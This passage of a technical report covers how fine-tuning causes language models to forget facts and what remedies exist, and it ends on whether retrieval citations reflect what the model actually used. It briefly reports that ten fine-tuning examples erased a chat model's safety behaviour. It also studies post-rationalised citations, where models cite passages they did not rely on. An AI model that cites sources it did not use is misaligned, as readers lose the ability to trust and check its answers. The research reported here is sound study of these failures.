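L_distill(θ) = (τ² / N) Σⱼ Σᵥ Pⱼ(v) · log [ Pⱼ(v) / Sⱼ(v) ].

L_task is the ordinary next-token loss. L_distill compares the teacher's probabilities P with the student's S over N positions, much as in the prompt distillation described earlier. In prompt distillation the teacher supplied the new knowledge, but here it has none of the new facts and is used only to keep the student's other answers from changing.

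The number λ sets how strongly it does so. The model forgot more with λ at 0.1 or 0.5 and learned the new facts much more slowly at 1.5, so the researchers chose 1. The temperature τ changes how sharply the probabilities favour the most likely tokens. Setting it to 0.5, as the researchers did, squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

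With this loss, accuracy on the held-out facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, while the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts. Methods that limit changes to the weights did much worse. For example, the best LoRA run kept 83.4% accuracy. The loss worked equally well when it covered only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but it had no effect when it covered 76 random ones. The model therefore needs to preserve its ranking of the plausible answers, such as Italy ahead of Greece for a question about Milan.

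Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only in passing. Accuracy on the held-out facts dropped 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation. This test is closer to how people fine-tune models in practice, but it used only 229 questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered about six fewer questions correctly than the base model, a difference of 2.6 points.

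### Names that resemble other names

To find out why models forget facts, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names made from parts of real place names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question, the kind of answer and the training procedure were the same for both groups.

The model learned all the invented facts in every run. Its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points with a million city-like names, but by at most 4 points with a million random identifiers. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random labels hardly changed either figure, so the place names caused the forgetting.

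In a finer test with 10,000 facts, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal vectors for the invented names matched those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on known facts |
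|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as an associative memory, which links a key (here the vector for a place) to an answer. One training step on a new place j with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old place h by

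δ = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨kⱼ, kₕ⟩.

The angle brackets are dot products, and η is the learning rate. The vectors u belong to the answers and the vectors k to the places, and ū is the average answer the model currently predicts. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of Greece for Milan, and the last factor makes the increase larger the more the vectors for Bergadena and Milan overlap. After enough such steps, Greece can score higher than Italy for Milan. The formula correctly predicts the order of the four rows, but not the size of the losses.

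The term "casing bolts" in the pump manual resembles many things a model already knows about bolts, so learning a fact about casing bolts might disrupt related knowledge more than learning one about a random part number would. But the experiment covered only places and countries.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

A model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning may still store the fact but be unable to reach it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples cut its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%. The researchers thought it implausible that so little training had erased the effect of about 100,000 safety examples. Brief training on a few examples from earlier training can undo this kind of forgetting.

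A model can lose old facts before it learns new ones, which is another clue to the cause. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a model with 44 million weights on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. Its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, when it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. The attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, barely changed. A tiny network without attention showed the same collapse, so Zucchet and colleagues attributed it to the feed-forward layers, where they expected the facts to be stored.

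Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) then showed in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* that such a collapse can reverse. They invented two groups of 2,000 people, A and B, and gave each group its own half of the possible answers to each question. For example, hometowns in group A came from one list of cities and hometowns in group B from another. After a small model had learned both groups perfectly, the researchers fine-tuned it on 500 new people and never showed it the old ones again.

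When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When they came only from B's half, recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then slowly declined. Since the training data contained nothing about A, the model must have retained the recovered facts through the collapse.

### How a shared shift hides old facts

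Palit and colleagues reproduced all three stages in an associative memory with just two layers. Each fact i has a key, which stands for the person and the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key is

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ.

The vector μ is the same for every fact, eᵢ is random and specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys share. In the biographies, the shared part comes from the wording, because questions about hometowns differ only in the name. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state, hᵢ = W₁kᵢ. A normalisation step then rescales hᵢ to a fixed length, as the layers of current language models do, and the second layer turns the result into probabilities for the answers.

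Training on a new fact adjusts W₁, and this moves the hidden state of every fact whose key overlaps with the new one. The random parts of two keys are almost unrelated, so any two keys overlap by about α. Each old hidden state therefore moves at the rate

dh/dt ≈ −α · δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error of the new facts, expressed as a direction in which the loss would rise. When all the new answers lie in B's half, the errors share a large component, and correcting them pushes every hidden state towards that half. Palit and colleagues call this movement the common shift. The facts about A now lose to answers from the wrong half, but the differences between them survive. Even at the lowest point of the collapse, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for most of them. When the new answers come from both halves, the pushes largely cancel.

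Normalisation explains the recovery. Let s be the length of the shift and σ the length of the part of a hidden state that is specific to one fact. After rescaling, the specific part makes up σ/√(s² + σ²) of the total length. Without a shift, that is 1, but if the shift is three times as long as the specific part, it is only 0.32. Whether the shift grows depends on whether this shrinking helps the new facts:

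ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

Here d is the number of entries in a hidden state. The margin γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the new facts' correct answers over the model's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the parts specific to each fact. At first the specific parts favour wrong answers, so γ_ind is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, γ_ind turns positive and the shift interferes with the right answers. Training then shrinks the shift for all facts, including the old ones, and the facts about A become readable again. Without normalisation, they stayed unreadable.

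Meanwhile, changes specific to single facts keep building up and cause the final erosion. Palit and colleagues separated the two processes in the small language model too. For each type of question, they measured the average change in the output scores for A's facts and subtracted it. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The collapse had hidden the knowledge, since one shared correction could undo it, whereas erosion damages the facts one by one.

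### The collapse in a pretrained model

The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, on 422 facts that it already got right. They fine-tuned it in one run on invented people with random employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages, and in another on real but obscure products and their manufacturers. In both runs, the answers in the new facts differed from those in the tested facts.

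Recall of the old facts collapsed in both cases but recovered only after training on the invented people. An invented name gives no clue to the answer, so the shared direction soon stops helping. A product often gives a clue to its maker, as a car model does to its carmaker, so the shared direction remains useful and training never reverses the shift. The old facts were still in the model, however. When Palit and colleagues removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix, most of the old facts returned. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but the edited model still recalled more old facts than an unedited model with the same accuracy on the new ones.

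The facts in a pump manual are more like the facts about products than those about invented people, because a bolt's size hints at its torque limit. So the manufacturer should not count on further training to restore the model's old knowledge. Palit and colleagues also expect the recovery to be weaker on real data. However, their two sets of new facts differed in other ways that might explain the contrast.

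### Capacity, copied behaviour or interference

A model may forget because it runs out of capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6 million weights on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on more Spanish while penalising changes to their earlier outputs. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but one pretrained on 17,000 could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Some small commercial-style models are pretrained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so they may be close to capacity.

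Limited capacity can't explain Kaplan and colleagues' results, however. Marek and colleagues estimate that a model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, so 1.5 billion weights can hold at least 3 billion bits. Recording which of roughly 200 countries a place is in takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million invented places need about 8 million bits, well under 1% of that capacity. Limited capacity would also have done as much damage with random identifiers as with city-like names.

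Another explanation, from *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), is that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to answer without knowledge, and it then does the same for other questions it can't answer. This fits the results of Shen and colleagues, whose models stopped saying when they didn't know an answer, and of Gekhman and colleagues, who saw errors spread to other kinds of question. But it doesn't explain why old facts disappear, because the random identifiers trained the same behaviour as the city-like names and did almost no harm to old facts.

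Interference between overlapping facts is the best-supported explanation for that loss. It accounts for the effect of the names, and for why damage rises steadily with similarity and why self-distillation works. It may also partly explain why models admit ignorance less often after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3's internal vectors for answerable and unanswerable questions formed separate groups, and Shen and colleagues found that full fine-tuning merged them.

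The details remain unsettled. Palit and colleagues could cause or prevent the collapse by changing the new answers, while Kaplan and colleagues found that the type of answer hardly mattered. The results may differ because Kaplan and colleagues compared the answers after the model had learned all the new facts, when a temporary shift could have disappeared. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, a change that resembles the common shift.

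Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models and one-sentence facts about people, places and products, many of them invented. The experiments on interference used models with at most 8 billion weights, and the recovery without any old examples has appeared only in models of up to 1 billion. A manual also contains procedures, tables and explanations that refer to one another, and none of these experiments measured how much training on such a document disturbs a model's existing knowledge.

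## How far can forgetting be prevented?

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting by teaching two models about 200 fictional writers. The facts came from TOFU, a public set of 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each writer. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers tested the models on 400 reworded multiple-choice questions about the writers. They also compared the models' scores on four general tests before and after training.

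| Test | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | 53.5% → 83.5% | 52.8% → 83.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | −19.6 points | −3.6 points |
| IFEval (following detailed instructions) | −9.4 points | −21.7 points |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | −7.3 points | −10.4 points |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | −2.0 points | −0.3 points |
| Average of the four general tests | −9.6 points | −9.0 points |

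The untrained models scored above 50% on people who don't exist, so many of the wrong options must be easy to rule out. Some of the damage reflects shorter replies more than lost knowledge. Qwen3-4B's average reply on IFEval shrank from 1,721 characters to 572, and many of the test's instructions call for long replies. But the model also got worse at answering factual questions, losing 13.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test that offers popular misconceptions as wrong answers.

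Prashant and colleagues then tested a range of remedies on the same task, including their own, FINCH, in the last row. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy on the invented authors and the average change on the four general tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.5% / −9.6 | 83.3% / −9.0 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 83.5% / −5.4 | 82.8% / −6.4 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 82.5% / −15.7 | 80.8% / −20.2 |
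| LoRA | 82.3% / −7.4 | 82.0% / −5.3 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% / −1.5 | 69.5% / −1.4 |
| Less weight on surprising tokens (TALR) | 62.5% / −2.5 | 63.3% / −4.8 |
| Surprising tokens ignored (STM) | 53.8% / +0.6 | 50.8% / −3.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% / +0.1 | 84.3% / −1.2 |

### Old data and old weights

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, write the loss as

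L = L_new + λ · L_old,

where L_old is the average loss on the replayed examples and λ sets how much they count. Replay needs the old data, and few developers publish what they pretrained their models on. Public text can stand in for it, as in the Wikipedia-scale experiment described earlier, which mixed ordinary pretraining text into the new data.

Lu and colleagues replayed data from earlier rounds of fine-tuning, which a company would still have. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. Its average score on MMLU and the two kinds of mathematics was 52.1 without replay and 52.8 with replay at fixed intervals. A schedule that replays the examples most at risk of being forgotten raised the average to 54.5. Gains on two other models were similarly small.

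Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses the old data only to find out which weights matter. It then penalises changes to those weights:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i before fine-tuning, and Fᵢ measures the weight's importance. To estimate Fᵢ, the engineer takes N old examples, calculates how strongly a small change in the weight would change the log-probability of each right answer, and averages the squares:

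Fᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ (∂ log P(yₙ | xₙ; θ*) / ∂θᵢ)².

A weight with F = 100 that moves by 0.01 incurs the same penalty as a weight with F = 1 that moves by 0.1. Training can therefore change less important weights more freely.

The penalty in the table treats all weights as equally important, so it needs no old data. It roughly halved the damage on Qwen3-4B and reduced it less on Llama. When Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to follow instructions in Galician, the penalty made the damage worse (−18.6 points with it, −14.3 without). An experiment in *MIXSD* (2026) suggests why. Across about 40 saved versions of each of three models, the total distance the weights had moved correlated only weakly with how much a model had forgotten (0.02 to 0.34). Movement along the directions that F marks as important correlated more strongly (0.56 to 0.82). *MIXSD* estimated F from the same five tests it used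 to measure forgetting, which probably raised the second set of correlations. None of the studies in this section tested elastic weight consolidation itself.

Averaging the weights of the base model and the fine-tuned model needs no old data either, but in the table it did more damage than plain fine-tuning. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* that combining the two models preserved general knowledge, so the result seems to depend on the task or on how the models are combined. LoRA helped a little on both models in the table, which fits the earlier results, where it slowed the loss of old facts but didn't prevent it.

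### Ignoring surprising tokens

Tokens that the model considers unlikely have a high loss and push the weights hardest. Several methods therefore reduce their influence. Selective Token Masking (STM), from *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025), leaves them out of the loss. TALR, from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, multiplies each token's loss by

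w = p^(1/τ),

where p is the probability the model gives the token and τ is a typical token loss in the current batch.

These methods preserve the model's abilities largely by not teaching it the new facts. In the pump manual, the model gives the torque limit, "40", a probability of 0.02, which is a loss of 3.9. Prashant and colleagues set STM to drop every token with a loss above 2.5, so it would drop this number and train on the rest of the sentence. With τ = 1, TALR would give the number a fiftieth of its normal weight. In the table, STM taught both models almost nothing about the invented authors.

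Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, saw the same problem with 1,176 facts of housing law. They scored models by how often they ranked a true answer above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Qwen3.5 9B scored 0.56 before training, 0.65 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.53 after fine-tuning with a method that weights each token by its probability. Surprise was not the only obstacle, since citations took up 81% of the loss in this kind of legal text and the answers themselves 5%. When Heimann and Jacob gave answers, citations and other prose equal shares of the loss, the score rose to 0.76.

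*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reduces a token's weight only when the model was confident of a different token, and keeps its full weight when the model was unsure. It should therefore let a model learn the limit of 40, since many numbers seemed possible before training. It might hinder the later change to 35, because by then the model would be confident of 40.

### Training on the model's own words

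Training text can surprise a model with its wording as well as its facts. A person might write "Do not exceed 40 N·m on these" where the model would have phrased it differently, and plain fine-tuning teaches the model both the number and the phrasing. Distillation from the model's own outputs removes most of the need to learn the phrasing. Kaplan and colleagues used it to keep a model close to an earlier copy that knew none of the new facts. Two other methods from 2026 instead use a copy that has the new fact in its context.

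*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model first answers a question on its own. A copy of the model that can see an example answer then processes this attempt, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's at every token. Prompt distillation, described earlier, also used a copy, which could see the document, but here the model trains on its own attempts, including its mistakes.

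Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles to teach Qwen2.5 7B about natural disasters of 2025. With their method, the model answered 89% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 91% when the original model was always given the right article. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98%, 80% and 100%, respectively.

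The main tests of forgetting used three skills (science questions, calling software tools and medical reasoning), not the disaster facts. The method preserved general abilities much better than ordinary fine-tuning, though not completely. It took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long, and it needs a model that can learn from an example in its context. On the science questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but four points higher for one with 7 billion and seven points higher for one with 14 billion.

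MIXSD prepares its training text in advance, which takes less compute. Two versions of the base model, only one of which is given the new fact, write each answer together. At every token, the program uses the uninformed version's choice with probability λ and the informed version's choice otherwise. The model then trains on the finished text in the usual way. In the study's factual data, tokens with a loss above 8 made up 27% to 42% of ordinary training answers, but 4% to 8% of the mixed ones with λ at 0.3.

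The researchers tested the method on facts about invented people, places and organisations. They measured general ability as the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

| Model | General ability before training | Plain fine-tuning: new facts / general ability | MIXSD, λ = 0.5: new facts / general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 56.5% | 99% / 14.3% | 97% / 40.3% |
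| Qwen3 4B | 82.6% | 100% / 43.2% | 89% / 77.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.2% | 100% / 46.1% | 97% / 72.4% |

The 8-billion-parameter model kept all its general ability, while the smallest model still lost more than a quarter of its general ability. Raising λ to 0.7 on the largest model cut its recall of the new facts to 73%. These scores measure direct recall of the trained facts, not how well the models would answer reworded questions.

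Plain fine-tuning also changed the kind of mistakes the models made. After the smallest model was trained on a larger set of invented facts, about half of its wrong answers on MMLU contained invented names from the training data, and nearly all the rest were short stock replies without reasoning. Only 0.4% of its wrong answers were real attempts at the question, compared with at least 71% with MIXSD.

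### FINCH: a learning rate that follows the loss

FINCH varies the learning rate, leaves the training data and the loss unchanged, and needs no old data. Prashant and colleagues derived the method from a limit on how much a single training step can harm old knowledge.

A training step moves the weights by the learning rate η times the gradient, which records how the loss would respond to a change in each weight. The step can therefore change the log-probability of an old answer by at most about η times the length of the gradient, times a constant. The length of the gradient is in turn at most a constant times the square root of the loss L on the current batch. Roughly speaking, a model that already predicts the new text well has little left to correct. Combining the two gives

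ΔL_old ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L,

where ΔL_old is the rise in the loss on old material and C₁ and C₂ are constants. For small η the second term hardly counts. With a fixed learning rate, the limit is highest at the start of training, when the new material is least familiar. FINCH keeps the first term constant by setting

η = κ / √L.

Suppose the learning rate is η = κ/√L, and the loss L is 4 early in training and 0.25 later. The rate is then 0.5κ early and 2κ later, so η√L equals κ both times. With a fixed rate, the early step could do four times as much harm as the later one, because √L falls from 2 to 0.5.

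As the loss approaches zero, the formula would give a very large learning rate, so the software caps the rate at 0.00005. It also uses a running average of the loss, which stops one unusual batch from changing the rate abruptly.

The proof only bounds how bad each step could be, and the total bound grows with the number of steps. It also assumes the simplest form of gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, a common training algorithm that rescales each weight's step so that its size depends much less on the size of the gradient. The case for FINCH therefore depends on its experimental results.

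The results on Qwen3-4B are very good. The model learned about the authors as well as with plain fine-tuning, to within one question, and its MMLU score fell by 0.8 points instead of 19.6. The results on Llama 3 8B are weaker than the average of −1.2 suggests, because gains on one test partly offset losses on others. Llama lost 4.2 points on HellaSwag and 2.6 on MMLU, where it had lost only 3.6 with plain fine-tuning.

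Prashant and colleagues report that FINCH reduced forgetting by 93%. That figure compares total changes across two models and three tasks (the invented authors, chemistry questions and Galician), which were −61.9 points for plain fine-tuning and −3.9 for FINCH. FINCH's total includes improvements in two of the six cases, which offset some of its losses in the others. Counting only the losses, FINCH lost 5.7 points, a reduction of 91%.

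FINCH was less effective at keeping the model's stated confidence accurate. On TruthfulQA, the error in Qwen3-4B's stated confidence in its answers grew by 14.7 points after plain fine-tuning and by 9.1 with FINCH. A technician who relies on that confidence to decide when to doubt an answer would still be worse off than before the training.

### Is a small learning rate enough?

Lin, Wang and colleagues think a simpler remedy, lowering the learning rate, is usually enough. They argue that much of the forgetting in earlier studies came from rates that were too high. In one test, they fine-tuned three models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, on medical calculations such as working out a risk score from a patient's notes. They measured general ability by averaging scores on tests of instruction following, school mathematics and programming.

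| Learning rate | Medical calculations | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 millionths | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| 1 millionth | 53.4% | 69.2% |

The lower rate cost 2.4 points on the new task and saved 31 points of general ability.

Prashant and colleagues, however, found that models gained only roughly half as much new knowledge with a small learning rate. On the invented authors, Qwen3-4B gained 12 points, compared with 30 from plain fine-tuning, and Llama 3 8B gained 17, compared with about 31.

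The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in how much the model has to learn. Lin, Wang and colleagues found that their models already gave most tokens of the medical answers a high probability, whereas the names, birthplaces and books of invented authors are almost all new. The paper's theory predicts this difference, since the largest safe learning rate falls as the number of unlikely tokens in an example rises. On the chemistry questions, where less is new, the small learning rate came within 4 to 6 points of plain fine-tuning.

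Part of the gap may also come from Prashant and colleagues' setup. They chose the largest learning rate that lowered general ability by less than 2 points, then trained for at most five passes. A smaller rate needs more steps to change the weights by the same amount, and they did not test whether 20 or 50 passes would have taught the model the facts. A small rate is a sensible first choice for teaching a model to apply knowledge that it mostly has. For the pump manual's torque limit, the available evidence favours FINCH or distillation.

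### Tokens that the new data never use

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, October 2026) located a large share of forgetting in the output embeddings, a part of the model that most remedies don't single out. The output embeddings are the rows of a matrix, one for each token in the vocabulary. At the end of its calculation, a language model multiplies this matrix by h, a vector that represents the context, to get a score for each token.

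During training, the gradient for the row of token t is

(pₜ − 1[t = y]) · h,

where pₜ is the token's probability and 1[t = y] is 1 if t is the right next token and 0 otherwise. If a token never occurs in the new data, the second part is always 0. Every training step then pushes its score down slightly, and nothing pushes it back up.

These pushes are tiny, but AdamW enlarges them. It divides the average recent gradient of each weight by its typical size plus a small constant ε:

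step = η · m / (√v + ε).

When a tiny gradient always points the same way, m is about equal to √v, so the step is almost as large as the learning rate allows. For example, with √v at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the weight moves at 83% of the full rate. Han, Song and Park raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only, which cuts that weight's rate to 0.05%. A weight with a typical gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁴ still moves at 67% of the full rate.

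The change was tested by continuing to pretrain models with 160 million to 12 billion weights on Korean text, with forgetting measured as the rise in loss on English and program code. In seven of eight settings, it removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. That range excludes the smallest model because its training collapsed at the normal learning rate. The reduction also varied between runs, from 5% to 47% over six runs of one 410-million-weight model.

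The larger ε also works in combination with replay. On Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, replay with 1% of old text removed 28% of the forgetting, the larger ε removed 70%, and both together removed 80%. Correcting the embeddings after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Palit and colleagues restored most of the old facts in their model by editing it after training, but they edited all the weight matrices and tested individual facts rather than the loss on whole texts.

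The experiment also showed that much of LoRA's protection against forgetting came from keeping the output embeddings frozen, as LoRA normally does. On the same Qwen model, LoRA led to 12% less forgetting than full fine-tuning and 27% less learning. When the researchers trained the output embeddings as well, at LoRA's high learning rate, forgetting rose 23-fold.

How much the fix helps depends on the vocabulary of the new data. Korean text rarely uses English tokens, so the rows for those tokens drift. When Han, Song and Park fine-tuned on English instructions, the fix removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, most of which came from changes in other parts of the model. The fix's benefit for English mathematics lay in between. Depending on the model, the mathematics caused 4% to 11% as much forgetting as Korean did, and the fix removed 25% to 68% of it. A pump manual in English is probably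 closest to the mathematics, so the expected benefit is modest.

### Does the objection still hold?

Forgetting is no longer a sound general argument against training knowledge into a model. Plain fine-tuning with ordinary settings still seriously damages a model's general ability, and very small models lose a good deal of it even with a remedy. But with FINCH and MIXSD, models of 4 to 8 billion weights learned new facts with little or no loss of general ability in most tests, and neither method needed the original training data.

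Evidence becomes scarce above that size. Prashant and colleagues and the MIXSD researchers tested models with up to 8 billion weights, Han, Song and Park up to 12 billion, and Shenfeld and colleagues up to 14 billion. Only *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* reached 32 billion, and none of these studies covers models with hundreds of billions. Lin, Wang and colleagues also leave open whether mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, behave in the same way.

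TOFU is also small, with 4,000 short question-answer pairs, while the fine-tuning described earlier that matched retrieval used hundreds of millions of synthetic tokens. FINCH's upper bound on harm rises with every training step, so its results on TOFU don't guarantee the same protection over a run that long. Han, Song and Park did test 400 million tokens of program code, but only on a model with 410 million weights. Their fix removed 56% of the forgetting, and what remained was still large.

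General tests can also miss the losses closest to the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that teaching a model about invented places did the most damage to its knowledge of real places with similar names, a loss that would barely show up on MMLU. Shen and colleagues' models stopped indicating when they lacked an answer, which none of the four general tests measures. Before using a fine-tuned model, the pump manufacturer would need to test it with questions about other bolts and other pumps, including some that no document covers.

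## Can an answer be traced to its source?

An inspector who sees the answer "35 newton-metres" might ask whether any document gives that limit, whether the number came from that document or from the model's weights, and how someone without access to the system could check the answer. Support, cause and checkability are different properties, and a system can have one without the others.

Suppose the pump manufacturer uses retrieval and logs every question. The entry for the technician's question might look like this.

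| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the torque limit for the casing bolts? |
| Passage | "Tighten the casing bolts to no more than 35 newton-metres." |
| Version | Pump manual, second edition, page 31 |
| Answer | 35 newton-metres |

The entry shows which document states the limit, and the inspector can read it on page 31. If a technician got 40 as the answer a month earlier, the log also shows whether the index still held the first edition then.

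When an engineer asks a fine-tuned model for a torque limit, the model gives no record of where its answer came from. Every training example changed the same weights, so no part of them holds only the torque limit. If the engineer's company kept the training documents, the engineer can search them for a sentence that agrees with the answer, but the model may have learned the limit from another sentence or from the base model's training data.

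### How a model writes a citation

Many retrieval systems number the passages and prompt the model to put the matching number after each statement. The model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so the number can be wrong even when the log of retrieved passages is correct.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model can answer "Berlin" from its weights and then cite a passage that says so. That citation is correct but not faithful, and the paper calls this post-rationalisation.

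In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what triggers a citation by giving Llama 3.1 8B the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to add a citation or to end the sentence. An early layer marks a name, such as Uganda, that appears in both the document and the question, and this mark strongly affects whether the model cites the document. The internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. The model can therefore cite a document because the names match, through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from questions about a single fact.

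Wallat and colleagues tested for the same weakness by editing the passages given to Command R+, a 104-billion-weight model built for retrieval. They took a short phrase from one of the model's answers and added it to a passage that the model had not cited. The model then cited that passage for the same statement in 57% of cases when the passage was on the right topic, and in 12% when it was random.

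These rates are probably too high for a typical system. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B and compared each result to a run without the added words. They also counted every answer, while the original test counted only those that repeated the phrase. The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on web pages. Three search agents, trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, did no better. The sample was large enough to detect a change of about seven points.

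The test shows that matching words affect which passages a model cites, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from the model's weights. The added words can also make the altered passage appear to support the answer. In one case, Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary about the Joker, and the model cited the summary for the claim that Ledger played the Joker.

### Changing the passage to find the cause

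A more direct test is to change the fact in the passage and ask again. If the technician's system answers 35 and the engineer edits the passage to read 38, a model that relies on the passage should answer 38. Abbas, Zia and Windridge did this with dates and other numbers in Wikipedia passages in *Cited but Unused* (2026). If the model repeated the original value, they counted the answer as coming from memory.

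| Model | Answers from memory | Share of those answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The four largest models cited a passage almost as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages. The share of answers from memory also depended on the size of the edit. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off to 16.3% when it was more than a century off. This fits the earlier finding that models resist implausible passages. Before correcting their method, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not the titles. The model could still read the true year in a heading, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

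They also tested a standard automatic check, a model that judges whether a passage implies a statement. It was no better than chance at finding the answers that came from the answering model's memory. This is partly a failure of the checking model, because the edited passages contradicted those answers and a better checker should have detected that. In normal use, however, the passage and the answering model's memory usually agree, and then checking whether the passage supports the answer cannot show which one the model used.

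With a private manual, the model is much less likely to answer from memory instead of the retrieved passage. When Qwen2.5 7B could produce the fact without any passage, 13.2% of its answers came from memory, versus 2.9% when it could not. The base model can't produce the pump's torque limit on its own, so the passage is by far the most likely source of the answer.

Removing passages one at a time gives a rougher picture of their effect. *ProvenAI* (2026) reports that a model, asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, answered correctly and cited exactly the two right documents. But removing one of those documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the citations. This is a single example, but anyone with the log can run the same test on their own system, since it takes only one more answer per passage.

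A technician may not care whether an answer came from the cited document or from the model's weights. *Citation Failure* (2025) argues that models should cite relevant documents even for facts they already know, so that readers can verify the response. That makes sense if citations are meant for checking. The origin of the answer matters when the document changes, because an answer that came from the weights will not reflect the new edition.

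### Do the cited pages support the answers?

A reader can check an answer only if the citation leads to a page that supports it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports on up to 130 research questions. They fetched every cited page and had a model judge whether it supported the statement it was cited for. The table shows results for five of the commercial models.

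| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

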